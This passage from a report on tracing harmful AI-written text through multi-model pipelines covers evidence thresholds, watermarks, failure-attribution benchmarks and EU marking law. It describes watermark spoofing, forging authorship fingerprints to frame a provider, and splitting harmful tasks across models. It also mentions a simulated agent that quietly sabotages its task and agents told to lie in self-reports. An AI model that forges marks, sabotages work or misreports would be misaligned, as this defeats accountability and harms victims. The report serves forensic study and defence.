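If some trace of model A survives in D's post, a classifier may identify A as the source. The steps an investigator can fairly take next depend on how much harm a mistake would cause. A mistaken request to search a provider's logs wastes time and exposes innocent customers' messages. A mistaken suspension can cut a business off from a service it depends on, and a mistaken lawsuit or prosecution can deprive somebody of their savings, reputation or freedom.

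### Thresholds for different uses

A simple rule from decision theory turns these harms into thresholds. Let p be the probability that the accusation is right, B the benefit of acting on a right one and C the harm of acting on a wrong one. Acting does more good than harm on average if

p > C / (B + C).

If a successful log search does four times as much good as a mistaken one does harm, a search is justified when the attribution is more than 20% likely to be correct. If a wrongful suspension does nine times as much harm as a justified one does good, the threshold is 90%, and if a wrongful prosecution does 99 times as much harm as a justified one does good, it is 99%. These weights are invented, and people will disagree about the right ones, but most reasonable choices would put the thresholds far apart.

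The law also requires different levels of proof for different actions. A civil claim must usually be more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which has no official percentage. A search warrant requires less proof than either. According to Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025), the warrant that a federal court in Maine issued in *U.S. v. Hoehner* is the first known federal search warrant asking OpenAI for user data.

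A sensible division for AI text might look like this:

| Use | What a mistake does | Evidence that might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an inquiry | Wastes time and exposes innocent customers' messages | One weak lead, such as a style match |
| Suspending an account | Cuts off an innocent customer | A log match to that account, a human review and a real chance to appeal |
| Suing or prosecuting | Costs an innocent person money, reputation or freedom | Independent records linking the text to a model, an account and a person, with error rates from similar cases |

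The three uses need different levels of accuracy. In the earlier test on heavily paraphrased text, the classifier picked the right model out of eight 56% of the time. That makes it a good guide to which provider to ask first, but accusations based on it would be wrong 44% of the time.

### A worked example

Forensic scientists usually express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio (LR), which compares how probable the evidence is under two competing explanations:

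LR = P(evidence | the named model is the source) / P(evidence | it is not).

An LR of 1 means the evidence favours neither explanation. To update a belief, multiply the odds held before seeing the evidence by the LR:

new odds = old odds × LR.

If eight models are equally likely to be the source of a text, the odds for any one of them start at 1 to 7. Suppose the classifier is right 56% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly across the other seven models. It then wrongly attributes 44% / 7, or 6.3%, of each model's texts to any given other model. When it names a model, the likelihood ratio is 56 / 6.3, or 8.9, which raises the odds for that model to 8.9 / 7, or 1.27 to 1. The probability that the named model is the source is therefore 56%, which leaves a 44% chance that the source is another model.

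Now suppose the provider's log contains an output that matches the post, and that such a match is 100 times as likely if the model is the source as if it is not. If the match is independent of the classifier's result, the odds that the model is the source rise to 127 to 1, a probability of about 99%. Most of that certainty comes from the log, since the match alone would have given 93%.

Real classifiers make more mistakes with some models than with others, so the likelihood ratio (LR) depends on which model is named. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 75% of one model's texts but also attributes 15% of every other model's texts to it. The LR is only 5, and the probability that the named model is the source is 42%. A model whose texts are identified unusually well can therefore be easier to accuse wrongly, if the classifier also attributes too many other models' texts to it.

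### When the calculation fails

Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the log search is equally likely to wrongly match an innocent model whether or not the classifier has identified it. This may not be true if the fraud script uses stock phrases that the identified model also tends to use, because those phrases could lead both the classifier and the search to produce the same false match.

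Suppose the search finds a match 90% of the time when the model is the source and 0.9% of the time when it isn't, which gives the LR of 100. But among texts that the classifier has wrongly attributed to the model, the search finds a match 18% of the time, because those texts resemble the model's writing. The second LR is therefore 90 / 18, or 5, and the final probability that the model is the source is 86%. The chance of blaming the wrong model is about 17 times higher than the first calculation suggested. In a very large log, almost any common message has a match even when the model isn't the source, so the LR could be close to 1.

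The example also assumes that the true source is one of the eight candidates. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that an unlisted open-weight model wrote the original, and a 10% chance for each of the eight. Suppose too that the unlisted model writes so much like the named one that the classifier attributes 90% of its texts to the named model, about the rate at which one classifier attributed MiniMax's texts to Claude. After the classifier's result, the probability that the named model wrote the original is 20%, and the probability that the unlisted model did is 64%.

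An independent log match would still raise the named model's probability to 96%. But a fraudster might have written the script with the unlisted model and then asked the named one to proofread it. The log would then contain a genuine match, but one equally likely whether the named model wrote the script or only proofread it, so the named model's probability would rise only to 24%.

| Assumptions | After the classifier | After the log match |
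|---|---|---|
| Source is on the list, evidence independent | 56% | 99% |
| Source is on the list, evidence overlaps | 56% | 86% |
| Source may be missing, evidence independent | 20% | 96% |
| Source may be missing, named model may have proofread the text | 20% | 24% |

Testing for one model at a time can reduce the missing-source problem. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) tests whether a text came from a known model or from another, distinguishable source. It measures how surprising the text's tokens are, on average, to an evaluator model. As the text gets longer, this average settles at a value that depends on which model wrote it, so the test can set a limit on false positives. The paper proves that the rates of false positives and false negatives shrink exponentially with text length. In its experiments, performance levelled off at lengths between 30 and 150 tokens.

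That range includes posts as short as D's. But the test assumes that the investigator has both the prompt and the source's original text, and the fraud investigator has neither for A.

### Blaming the last model to touch the text

An intermediary is easy to accuse because the traces of its style and its watermark are the most recent in the text. Suppose C's watermark is readable in a longer version of D's post, and the test catches 95% of marked texts and wrongly flags 3 in 100,000 others. The likelihood ratio in favour of C having written those words is about 30,000. But C would have left the same watermark whether it invented the fraud or only summarised it, so the likelihood ratio between those two explanations is 1.

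*Forensic science activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for England and Wales, distinguishes between source-level questions about where a trace came from, activity-level questions about what somebody did, and offence-level questions about legal liability. According to the guidance, confusing these levels can lead to misleading testimony and wrong verdicts. C's watermark shows where the wording came from, which is a source-level question. To find out what C did, investigators need C's input or a signed record of what it received. A court must decide whether C's operator committed fraud.

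### Imitation and forgery

Somebody may also try to make another model look responsible. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that classifiers attributed deliberately rewritten news summaries to a chosen target model 70.2% of the time. If somebody had a motive to frame a provider, a style match may be about as likely whether the provider was framed or responsible, and higher classifier accuracy on ordinary text would not change that.

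A genuine-looking watermark can also mislead investigators. In a spoofing attack, someone makes harmful text carry the watermark of a model that didn't write it. In piggyback spoofing, they alter text that the model did watermark and leave the mark intact, as in the earlier example of the deleted "never". Watermark studies usually measure false-positive rates on text that nobody has tried to forge, so those rates don't reflect the risk of spoofing.

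Several defences tie the mark more closely to the content. A watermark based on meaning is harder to forge from scratch but can survive edits of that kind. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) describes a refinement by An et al., who trained the sentence encoder to react to changes in meaning and ignore harmless rewording. *DualGuard* (2025) uses a two-stream watermark designed to resist paraphrasing and spoofing and to help trace forged text.

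*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* combines a robust watermark signal with a fragile one, using a separate key for each. Much of the robust signal survives editing, but any visible change to the text weakens the fragile one. The detector compares the two signals' scores and returns Intact, Tampered or No-Watermark. In tests on two language models, this method detected tampering more often than any other method compared.

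A verdict of Tampered would protect the origin model from automatic blame, but in a pipeline it doesn't show who changed the text or whether the change introduced the harm. An honest summary changes the visible text as much as a malicious edit does. A translation could erase both signals.

The provider can also search its output log for the disputed text. If it finds nothing similar, forgery becomes more likely, but the provider has an interest in finding nothing. The result would be more credible if a neutral examiner ran the search, or if the log were chained and someone outside the company held its codes.

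### What forensic science requires

The UK regulator's guidance distinguishes investigative opinions from evaluative ones, which is close to the distinction between opening an inquiry and prosecuting. An investigative opinion suggests explanations for what the examiner found, without measuring how strongly the findings support them. An evaluative opinion compares at least two opposing explanations, typically the prosecution's and the defence's, and usually gives a likelihood ratio. A style match that tells the police which provider to contact is investigative. Presenting that match in court as proof of guilt would require an evaluative opinion.

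Few text classifiers produce a likelihood ratio (LR) directly. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) says that no current method for verifying a human author gives well-calibrated ratios without a separate calibration step. Calibration uses texts of known origin. If 40% of texts by the suspected source and 2% of texts by others score between 0.8 and 0.9, a score in that range has an LR of 20. A classifier's confidence figure, such as 90%, is not a substitute for this calibration.

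The calibration texts have to resemble the case. *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* (2024) says that a validation test must reproduce the conditions of the case and use relevant data. Using Amazon reviews by 3,227 people, it compares tests that match the difference in topic between two documents with tests that ignore it. It concludes that ignoring the difference could mislead a court. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (2025), which explains an international standard, likewise recommends methods that have been calibrated and validated under casework conditions.

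The relevant data for D's post would be Spanish texts of about 50 tokens that one model drafted in English, another translated and a third summarised. None of the experiments described earlier tested that combination, so they can't provide an error rate for this case.

An accuracy figure can mislead when it comes from the wrong kind of text. In April 2025 the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that Workado had trained or fine-tuned its AI-text detector to classify only academic writing, while presenting it as suitable for ordinary users. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but according to the FTC, independent testing found 53% on general-purpose text. The final order prohibits Workado from making such claims without competent and reliable evidence.

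Even careful validation leaves room for judgement. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) argues that an LR depends on the analyst's choice of model, and that statisticians can't objectively identify one model as correct. It proposes reporting the range of LRs that reasonable models give. In the worked example, an expert unsure how far the two pieces of evidence overlap might put the second LR between 5 and 100, which gives a final probability between 86% and 99%. That range might be acceptable in a civil claim but would be a serious problem in a prosecution.

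The expert is also not supposed to give that final probability in court, because it depends on the odds before the evidence, which the judge or jury must assess. Reading an LR of 100 as a 99% chance of guilt is the prosecutor's fallacy. If 10,000 customer accounts could equally well have produced the script, an LR of 100 for one of them means there is only about a 1% chance that it is the right account. The Forensic Science Regulator recommends that experts' reports state that strong support for one explanation doesn't make it the more likely one.

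### What courts and tribunals require

US federal judges use the Daubert standard to decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough to admit. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, lists its main factors: whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards that govern its use, and its acceptance among specialists. Mikros doubts that current AI-text detection can easily meet this standard, partly because detectors have high false-positive rates for people writing in English as a second language. A court shown only an average error rate could miss that problem.

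A New York case shows what can go wrong even when the penalty is small. Adelphi University ordered a student, Orion Newby, to attend a plagiarism workshop after the Turnitin detector gave an essay an AI score of 100%. Newby denied using AI to write it and submitted results from two other detectors that pointed to a human author, but the university rejected an appeal.

In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), the judge annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear the student's record. The university's conduct code required a preponderance of the relevant information, but the official who rejected the appeal had not considered the two contrary results. The same official had made the original decision, so the student had no meaningful appeal. An email from the professor had also undermined the accusation. The judgment rested on the university's reasoning and procedure,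 not on a general finding that AI detectors are unreliable. A provider that suspends accounts based on a detector's result could make the same mistakes.

Both the Newby and Workado cases concerned whether a machine had written a text, not which machine.

US judges have also considered a rule for AI evidence that a party presents without an expert. Existing Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on AI, but may not cover a witness who merely ran a program and printed the answer. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out a revised draft of a new Rule 707, which would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. The proposed notes would have judges consider:

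- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case
- what records it keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit its output
- whether independent evaluators have tested it
- whether the opposing side has access to it and enough information about how it works.

The notes say judges should usually exclude evidence from a system if nobody can explain how it reached its answer, though validation studies showing a low error rate could justify admitting it. That would matter for neural style classifiers, because it is hard to inspect how they attribute text to a particular model.

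The draft is not in force. The advisory committee held it back for further study in May 2026, and the committee above it agreed in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version would take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the wider project.

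Disclosing the evidence would be particularly difficult with watermarks. A defendant needs to be able to check the test, but anyone who obtains the secret key may be able to forge the watermark, so the provider would have good reason to withhold the key. A court could let a neutral expert run the detector on the disputed text and on innocent texts that the defence chooses. The defence could then measure false positives on material similar to the disputed text without receiving the key.

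## What counts as the origin when several models built the harm

An attribution strong enough for a court can still answer the wrong question. "Where did this harm come from?" has at least four possible meanings:

- Who first wrote the words?
- Who supplied the idea?
- Which step did the harm depend on?
- Which agent acted, by posting, sending or paying?

In the original fraud example, model A wrote the script, D posted it, and the idea came from A or from the customer's prompt. Small changes to the example lead to very different answers about what counts as the origin.

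Suppose model A lists common bank scams for a course on avoiding them, and model B turns one item on the list into a working script. C shortens the script and D posts it. The idea came from A's list, but B was the first to write anything harmful.

Or suppose the pipeline produces health advice. A's draft reads "Take two tablets every four hours, and no more than eight in a day." B translates it accurately. C, instructed to save space, leaves the daily limit out of its summary. D then posts advice that adds up to twelve tablets a day. A log search could lead the investigator to A's draft, which was safe, although the danger began with C's summary.

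In a third variant, no model does anything that looks wrong. A drafts a news item about a nurse who reported a safety problem at a particular hospital. B adds the nurse's ward from a local source, and C adds that the nurse was on duty on a certain night. The ward has 20 nurses, and 30 nurses worked in the hospital that night, but only one nurse is in both groups. D's post therefore identifies the whistleblower, although no single detail would have. Researchers have also found that people can split a harmful task across several models that each behave safely.

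| Variant | First wrote the words | Supplied the idea | Harm depended on | Acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fraud script | A | A or its customer | A | D |
| List of scams | B | A | B | D |
| Missing daily limit | A, reworded by C | A, in a safe form | C | D |
| Exposed whistleblower | A, B and C | Nobody | A, B and C | D |

Every step is necessary in the trivial sense that D would have had nothing to post if any earlier model had stopped. The fourth column uses a narrower test: whether a safe draft, or an accurate translation or summary with nothing added, would have prevented the harm.

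### Changing one step and running the rest again

Counterfactual attribution applies this test to a recorded run:

1. Keep everything before the chosen step as it was.
2. Replace the output of that step.
3. Let the later models run again on the new output.
4. Check whether the harm still occurs.
5. Do the same for the other steps.

In the health example, replacing C's summary with one that includes the daily limit removes the harm, but replacing B's translation with another accurate one doesn't if C leaves the limit out again.

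*Who Broke the System?* (2026) gives a formal version for runs that fail at their task. Let K be the set of steps at which a single correction turns failure into success. The decisive step is

t* = min K,

the earliest step in the set, and the agent that acted at that step is responsible. *ReCast* (2026) uses the same rule. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that several steps may pass the test, and that the first visible symptom may come later than the error that caused it.

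The result depends on what replaces the original output. These definitions use a correct action, whereas *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) mainly has the same model make the decision again from the same inputs. In the fraud example, A would probably respond to the same prompt with another fraud script, so the harm would remain and A's step would seem unimportant. Yet a refusal from A would have prevented the harm. Repeating a decision shows only whether the outcome depended on chance, so finding out whether a better output would have helped requires correcting the decision.

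When the harm is deliberate, changing the customer's prompt may be more informative. Shah's software can also edit what a model received, or switch to a different model from a chosen step onwards. An investigator could switch models to find out whether others would have written the script too.

### When the rerun gives no clear answer

Either of two mistakes can be enough to cause the harm. Suppose A omits the daily limit, and C would have left it out even if A had included it. Correcting A's draft alone doesn't help because C still removes the limit, and correcting C's summary alone doesn't help because C never received the limit. The set K is therefore empty, and the rule identifies no model as the origin even though two models made mistakes.

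The whistleblower example has the opposite problem. Removing any one of the three details protects the nurse, so A, B and C all pass the test. Choosing the earliest step would single out A only because it went first.

Shah deals with joint causes by calculating a Shapley value, which measures how much a step adds to the probability of harm, averaged over the possible combinations of other steps. One of Shah's tests uses an artificial run in which harm follows only if two particular steps both go wrong. By the formula Shah gives, each step goes wrong 30% of the time when repeated. The probability of harm is then:

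- 100% if both original decisions stay in place
- 30% if one stays and the software repeats the other
- 9% if the software repeats both.

Keeping one step's bad decision adds 21 percentage points when the other step is repeated and 70 points when it isn't, so its share is the average, 45.5 points. The other step has the same share, and together they account for the whole 91-point difference between 9% and 100%. Adding the two 70-point effects would give 140 points, which is more than the total. Shah's software estimated shares of 44 and 45 points, and about zero for a third step that had no influence.

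The same calculation gives each model half the cause when either mistake would have been enough. However, the number of combinations doubles with each step and passes a million at 20 steps, so the software has to estimate the shares from a sample of them. A share of the cause is also different from a share of the blame. For example, the calculation would give A, B and C equal shares in exposing the whistleblower, though each did an ordinary editing task.

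Reruns also vary, because language models choose words partly at random. Suppose C leaves out the daily limit in 20% of runs and happened to do so in this one. If the investigator has A write its draft again, B and C also run again, and the harm disappears 80% of the time, so A appears to have as much influence as C. Shah therefore looks for the latest step where a rerun still changes the outcome. D copies whatever it receives, so rerunning D changes nothing, and the rule correctly selects C.

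Measuring such effects takes many reruns. If 8 out of 10 are harmless, the 95% confidence interval for the true harmless rate runs from 49% to 94%. With 80 out of 100, it narrows to between 71% and 87%. Even with the randomness setting at zero, rounding and the way a provider groups requests can change a hosted model's output from one run to the next.

Shah validated the method on artificial cases and used simulated tools in the demonstrations, because rerunning a real payment would send the money again. To investigate the fraud example, an outsider would also need access to all four companies' systems, and the original model versions would still have to be available.

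Even with perfect reruns and an agreed account of what happened, investigators may disagree about which step to blame. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent has the job of catching an error and misses it, they hold that agent responsible. Suppose D had instructions to check the health advice against A's draft before posting it. Chen and colleagues' rule would identify D, whereas the earliest-correction rule would identify C.

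### How accurate the blame is when records exist

Most of the evidence comes from research on debugging. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Human experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive error. The benchmark tests whether a language model can identify both from the log.

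When given the whole log at once, the model identified the right agent in up to 54% of cases, but the right step in only about 13%. When it went through the log one step at a time, it identified the right step in 25.5% of failures from automatically assembled systems and 8.8% of failures from hand-designed systems.

These logs contained what the agents produced but not everything they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that for at least 21% of the failures, developers can't reliably identify the source from such logs. In the health example, an investigator without C's input can't tell whether C removed the daily limit or never received it.

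The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failures from three systems, with full inputs and software for rerunning them. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports more recent results on Who&When, obtained with Anthropic's Opus 5 and a map of how the steps influenced one another.

| Study | Evidence | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
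| Chen and colleagues | Full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Full records and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| *Adaptive Influence Graphs* | Who&When, automatically assembled systems | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| *Adaptive Influence Graphs* | Who&When, hand-designed systems | 63.8% | 29.3% |

In the tests by Chen and colleagues shown in the table, the investigating model also had the correct answer to the original task. Without it, accuracy with full records fell to 59.1% for the agent and 26.1% for the step. The Opus 5 results did not use the correct answer. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3% for the agent and 50.0% for the step with a method that first filters out irrelevant parts of the record. Recent methods have improved considerably on the 2025 baselines, but they still identify the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases.

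Some correct answers may also come largely from luck or weak reasoning. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found that GPT-4o identified the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-designed cases but the right step in only 6.9%, so it often blamed the right agent while pointing to the wrong step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that a method can score well by learning where in a log the labelled steps usually fall. It recommends comparing every result with a guess based on position alone.

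The labels are partly a matter of judgement. The experts who labelled TraceElephant initially had agreement scores of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. They settled uncertain cases by discussion. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead keeps several experts' attributions and their reasons, since one failure may have more than one valid explanation.

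Early errors seem especially hard to find, perhaps because a bad plan can look reasonable until something later goes wrong. In one of the systems that Chen and colleagues tested, accuracy in finding the decisive step was 8% when that step came in the first third of the run and 52% when it came in the last third.

### Errors across several agents

Some failures become visible only when an investigator compares several agents' work, as in the whistleblower example. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) starts with the type of error instead of the agent. The software takes a statement such as "An agent deviated from the specified task requirements" and has a language model judge whether the whole record supports it, contradicts it or leaves it unclear. The model goes on to identify the agent only if the record supports the statement.

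On Who&When, this approach reached F1 scores of 35 to 49 out of 100 for identifying the agent, depending on the language model. For identifying both the agent and the type of error, the scores were about 5 to 7. This gap suggests that explaining what an agent did wrong is much harder than identifying the agent. The F1 scores aren't directly comparable with the accuracy figures above. The method made agent identification worse for some models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose score fell from 55.6 to 43.3.

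In *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026), each agent reviewed its own part in the run, wrote a report and voted privately on which component was at fault. On 121 Who&When cases, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the votes identified the right agent 55.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% for a single model reading the whole log. The single model did worse than picking one agent at random, which would have been right about 36% of the time, but its task was harder because it could also blame several components or none.

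The votes were more accurate when the agents cast them independently. In a simulated trading firm with twelve agents, accuracy was 85.3% when each agent saw only its own report, and about 36% when the agents read one another's reports before voting. Most of the reports mentioned a conspicuous but harmless fault in a data feed, and agents began to add the analyst who used that feed to their list of suspects. Human investigators who share their suspicions too early might make the same mistake.

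A separate test simulated a children's rehabilitation clinic in which an agent called the Diagnosis Doctor worked first. In 180 trials where this agent was at least partly at fault, a single model identified exactly the right components 3 times, and usually blamed a later agent or found no fault. The full version of POIROT, in which agents also questioned one another, succeeded 45 times, a quarter of the trials.

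These benchmarks mostly measure failures to complete a task, such as a wrong answer or a program that doesn't pass its tests, rather than deliberate harm. A fraud pipeline that deceives its victims has done what its operator wanted, so its record may contain no obvious failure to investigate. The trading test came closer to sabotage, with an agent that was supposed to argue for an investment but quietly undermined the case for it. The full version of POIROT identified this agent in 3 of 51 runs. Asking agents to report on themselves would also help little if the operator had told them to lie.

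### Measuring how much of the chain survives

Comparing the agents' contributions requires records that show which agents were involved. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues propose two measures of whether records show this. Both start from the agent that acted and follow the chain of responsibility back to the person or organisation that began it.

Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions whose whole chain can be recovered. Attribution chain depth is the average number of links that can be recovered before the first gap.

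Suppose the fraud pipeline makes ten posts. Each has a chain of five links: D, C, B, A and the customer. For six posts, the records are complete. For the other four, C's records are missing, so the trail leads from D to C and stops. Attribution completeness is 6/10, or 60%, and chain depth is

(6 × 5 + 4 × 2) / 10 = 3.8.

One measure can rise while the other falls. If the records always led back to A but never to the customer, the average depth would rise to 4, while completeness would fall to zero. An investigator interested in the model might prefer those records, but one looking for the fraudster would not. The depth measure also doesn't count A's and B's records when C's are missing.

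A single chain doesn't describe the whistleblower example well, because A, B and C each added something of their own. For joint harms, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a network that connects two agents whenever one's output influenced the other's action. Completeness then means recovering the relevant part of the network. The recovered part would show that all three models contributed, but not how to divide responsibility among them.

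Nian and colleagues don't say how high either measure should be, and they have not yet fully audited a working system. They describe a monitoring tool that records which agent carried out each action, but only part of the chain that led to it. Implicit Execution Tracing can recover which agent wrote each part of a text, but not how the agents influenced one another.

### Holding the operator responsible

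There is a strong case for making the operator or publisher legally responsible, whichever model wrote the text. The company that published the health advice chose the models, gave C its instructions and decided whether anyone would check the result. It could have prevented the harm by checking the final text against the original draft, without knowing which model would make a mistake. Under that rule, someone who took too many tablets could sue one company without having to reconstruct how four AI systems interacted.

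The benchmark results support this argument, because if researchers with full records still often blame the wrong agent, a rule that makes compensation depend on finding the right one would leave many victims without a remedy. Operator liability also covers the whistleblower example, where there may be no faulty model to find. There is a precedent in publishing, where a newspaper can be liable for a libel in a reader's letter.

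Operators who have to pay for harm would also have a reason to keep good records and to negotiate compensation from the companies that supply their models. Those companies could argue about the origin among themselves after the victim has been paid. On this view, origin matters mainly for dividing the cost.

The argument is weaker when the goal is to prevent future cases. Suppose C leaves the limit out of 1% of medicine summaries, and 200 publishers use it. A judgment against one publisher compensates its victim but leaves C unchanged for the other 199. C's provider can't repair or withdraw it until someone traces the omissions to C. Replacing A, which wrote a safe draft, wouldn't prevent them. Chen and colleagues describe this kind of repair as the purpose of failure attribution.

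A provider can also begin repairs on weaker evidence than a lawsuit requires, because it can test its suspicion. If C drops the limit 1% of the time, 300 independent trials have a 95% chance of showing the fault at least once. If the fault doesn't appear, the provider can turn to another model in the pipeline.

Operator liability also works only if the operator is identifiable and able to pay. A fraudster who runs D under a false name may be neither. Even if the police find and stop that person, the customer account at provider A could belong to someone else, who can keep ordering scripts for other agents to post.

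## Which parts of a pipeline will carry marks, logs or IDs

Identifying the customer who ordered the script depends on whether provider A and the companies between A and the post kept records. People disagree about how often they will. Some argue that rules for a few large providers could cover most serious cases, because the most capable models run on their developers' own servers. Others reply that a single open-weight model rewriting the text on somebody's own computer may add no mark, keep no log that police can request and carry no ID, which is enough to stop the trace.

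Both sides can be right, because one is counting how often a given participant has a record and the other how often all of them do. Suppose 90% of the models in pipelines run at companies that keep logs, and each step is independent of the others. Provider A then has a record in 90% of cases, but all four participants have one in only 66% (0.9⁴). If the share is 70%, the figures are 70% and 24%.

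### What each missing participant costs

The table shows what happens in the fraud example if one participant has no records and the other three store both inputs and outputs.

| No records from | What the investigator can still do | What the investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| D | Find the post word for word in C's log and follow exact matches back to A | The posting agent's own account of what it did |
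| C | Search B's outputs for a Spanish text with the same content, then follow an exact match to A | The exact match between post and translation |
| B | Take the Spanish translation from C's log and search A's outputs for an English draft with the same meaning | The exact match between translation and draft |
| A | Read the English draft in B's log and identify the account that submitted it | The prompt and the account that ordered the script |

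An unlogged rewriter hinders tracing less than an unlogged origin model. If rewriter B or C is unlogged, the investigator has to search by meaning, which can fail or return innocent candidates, but the record that names A's customer still exists. If A, the origin model, is unlogged, that record doesn't exist, and a better search won't help.

With the 90% figure, A, B and C all have logs in 73% of cases. In another 17%, A has a log but B or C doesn't. If a search by meaning works in half of those cases, the investigator reaches A's customer in about 81% of all cases, compared with 73% if it never works.

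If A's log is missing, B's log still contains the draft as A wrote it. A style classifier could then work on the original English instead of a 50-token Spanish summary. On unaltered text, the classifiers described earlier were right 81% to 99% of the time when the true source was on their list.

However, assuming independence favours the first side, because a fraudster who expects an investigation can choose which step to run privately, and would probably choose the one that writes the script.

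### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems, while systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply (European Commission, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

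The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out one way to comply. The final version appeared on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission says companies that don't sign will have to show that their own measures are adequate.

The Code has two main rules for text. Signatories must put an imperceptible watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens. If the text is in a file such as a PDF or Word document, they must also attach digitally signed metadata, which is lost when someone copies the words out of the file. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the drafters discussed the 200-token threshold with major providers, and that Bontcheva says watermarking harms quality only in very short texts.

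These marks are meant to show that text is AI-made, not which agent or account produced it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that the duty focuses on how the content came about, "not on who created the content". They add that providers should not process information about the creator for marking and detection. A watermark containing a customer number, like the multi-bit designs described earlier, would be hard to reconcile with that advice. According to Uuk, Anthropic's watermark contains no identifying information, and nobody can trace it to a person, organisation or chat.

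A positive test may still reveal the provider, because each company's detector looks for that company's mark. The Code also encourages signatories to put the provider's name, the system's name and the time in a file's metadata, but doesn't require it.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The European Commission (2026) approved their content on 20 July but postponed formal adoption until all translations were ready.

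### A compliant pipeline with no watermark

If the four companies follow the guidelines and the Code, none of the models in the fraud example has to leave a watermark in D's post:

- A's draft goes straight to another model. Article 50(2) doesn't cover output that passes only between machines, such as messages between agents, if no person sees it. At 200 tokens, the draft in the earlier calculation is also just too short for the Code's rule.
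- B translates the draft, and the guidelines list translation among the minor changes that need no mark.
- C writes a summary. The guidelines say that summaries need marks, but the Code requires a watermark only above 200 tokens, and this summary has 50.
- D posts C's words unchanged, and the duty doesn't cover systems that merely reproduce existing content.

Many providers will probably mark more than this minimum. A company that builds the watermark into its model's text generation may not know whether a person or another machine will read the result, so A's draft could have a mark. But that mark would have to survive B and C. Signatories to the Code commit to making their best efforts to preserve metadata on material they receive, but the Code has no similar rule for a watermark in the wording, so B can translate the draft and erase A's watermark without breaking any commitment.

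According to the European Commission, Article 50(1) also requires an agent that deals directly with people to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. This is the closest the rules come to an agent ID. But the agent makes the disclosure to the person it is dealing with and doesn't have to sign it, so a scammer's agent could give a false name. Under the guidelines, providers also don't have to keep a full history of where content came from and who changed it, which the signed hand-over records would supply.

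### Models that anyone can download

Article 50 applies to AI systems, including open-source ones, but not to a model released without the software that would make it a usable system. The European Commission encourages the developers of such models to build in marking, but doesn't require it. Somebody who downloads a model, builds a system around it and puts it into service may become the provider and take on the duty to mark. In the fraud example, the fraudster could therefore be legally responsible for watermarking the script.

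In its comments on the second draft of the Code, WITNESS (2026), a human-rights group that works with video and other media, asked for stronger requirements on open-weight models and on keeping the chain of provenance intact. But Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes the final version's requirements for model-level marking as softened.

A developer could train a watermark into the model's parameters before releasing them, as *WoE Wrote It?* did, so that the mark doesn't depend on the user's software. But paraphrasing weakened that mark too, and people who have the parameters can train the model further, which could weaken or remove it. The mark would be most useful for tracing output from users who don't know or care that it is there.

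### What the Code expects after a paraphrase

The Code addresses rewriting. Bontcheva and colleagues list "paraphrasing" and "translation cycles" among the ordinary operations that marking and detection should withstand. Signatories must also test against deliberate attempts to remove, copy or alter a mark.

But the commitment applies only as far as is technically feasible and in line with the state of the art, and the Code sets no minimum detection rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories use their own tests. If one company paraphrased its samples lightly and another used a strong modern model, their results would not be comparable. A translation cycle presumably means translating text into another language and back, which is milder than B's one-way translation into Spanish.

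The drafters were more doubtful about forensic detection, their term for recognising AI text by its style. They judged these methods not yet mature enough to meet the law's requirements and made them optional.

### Who has signed, and who can test

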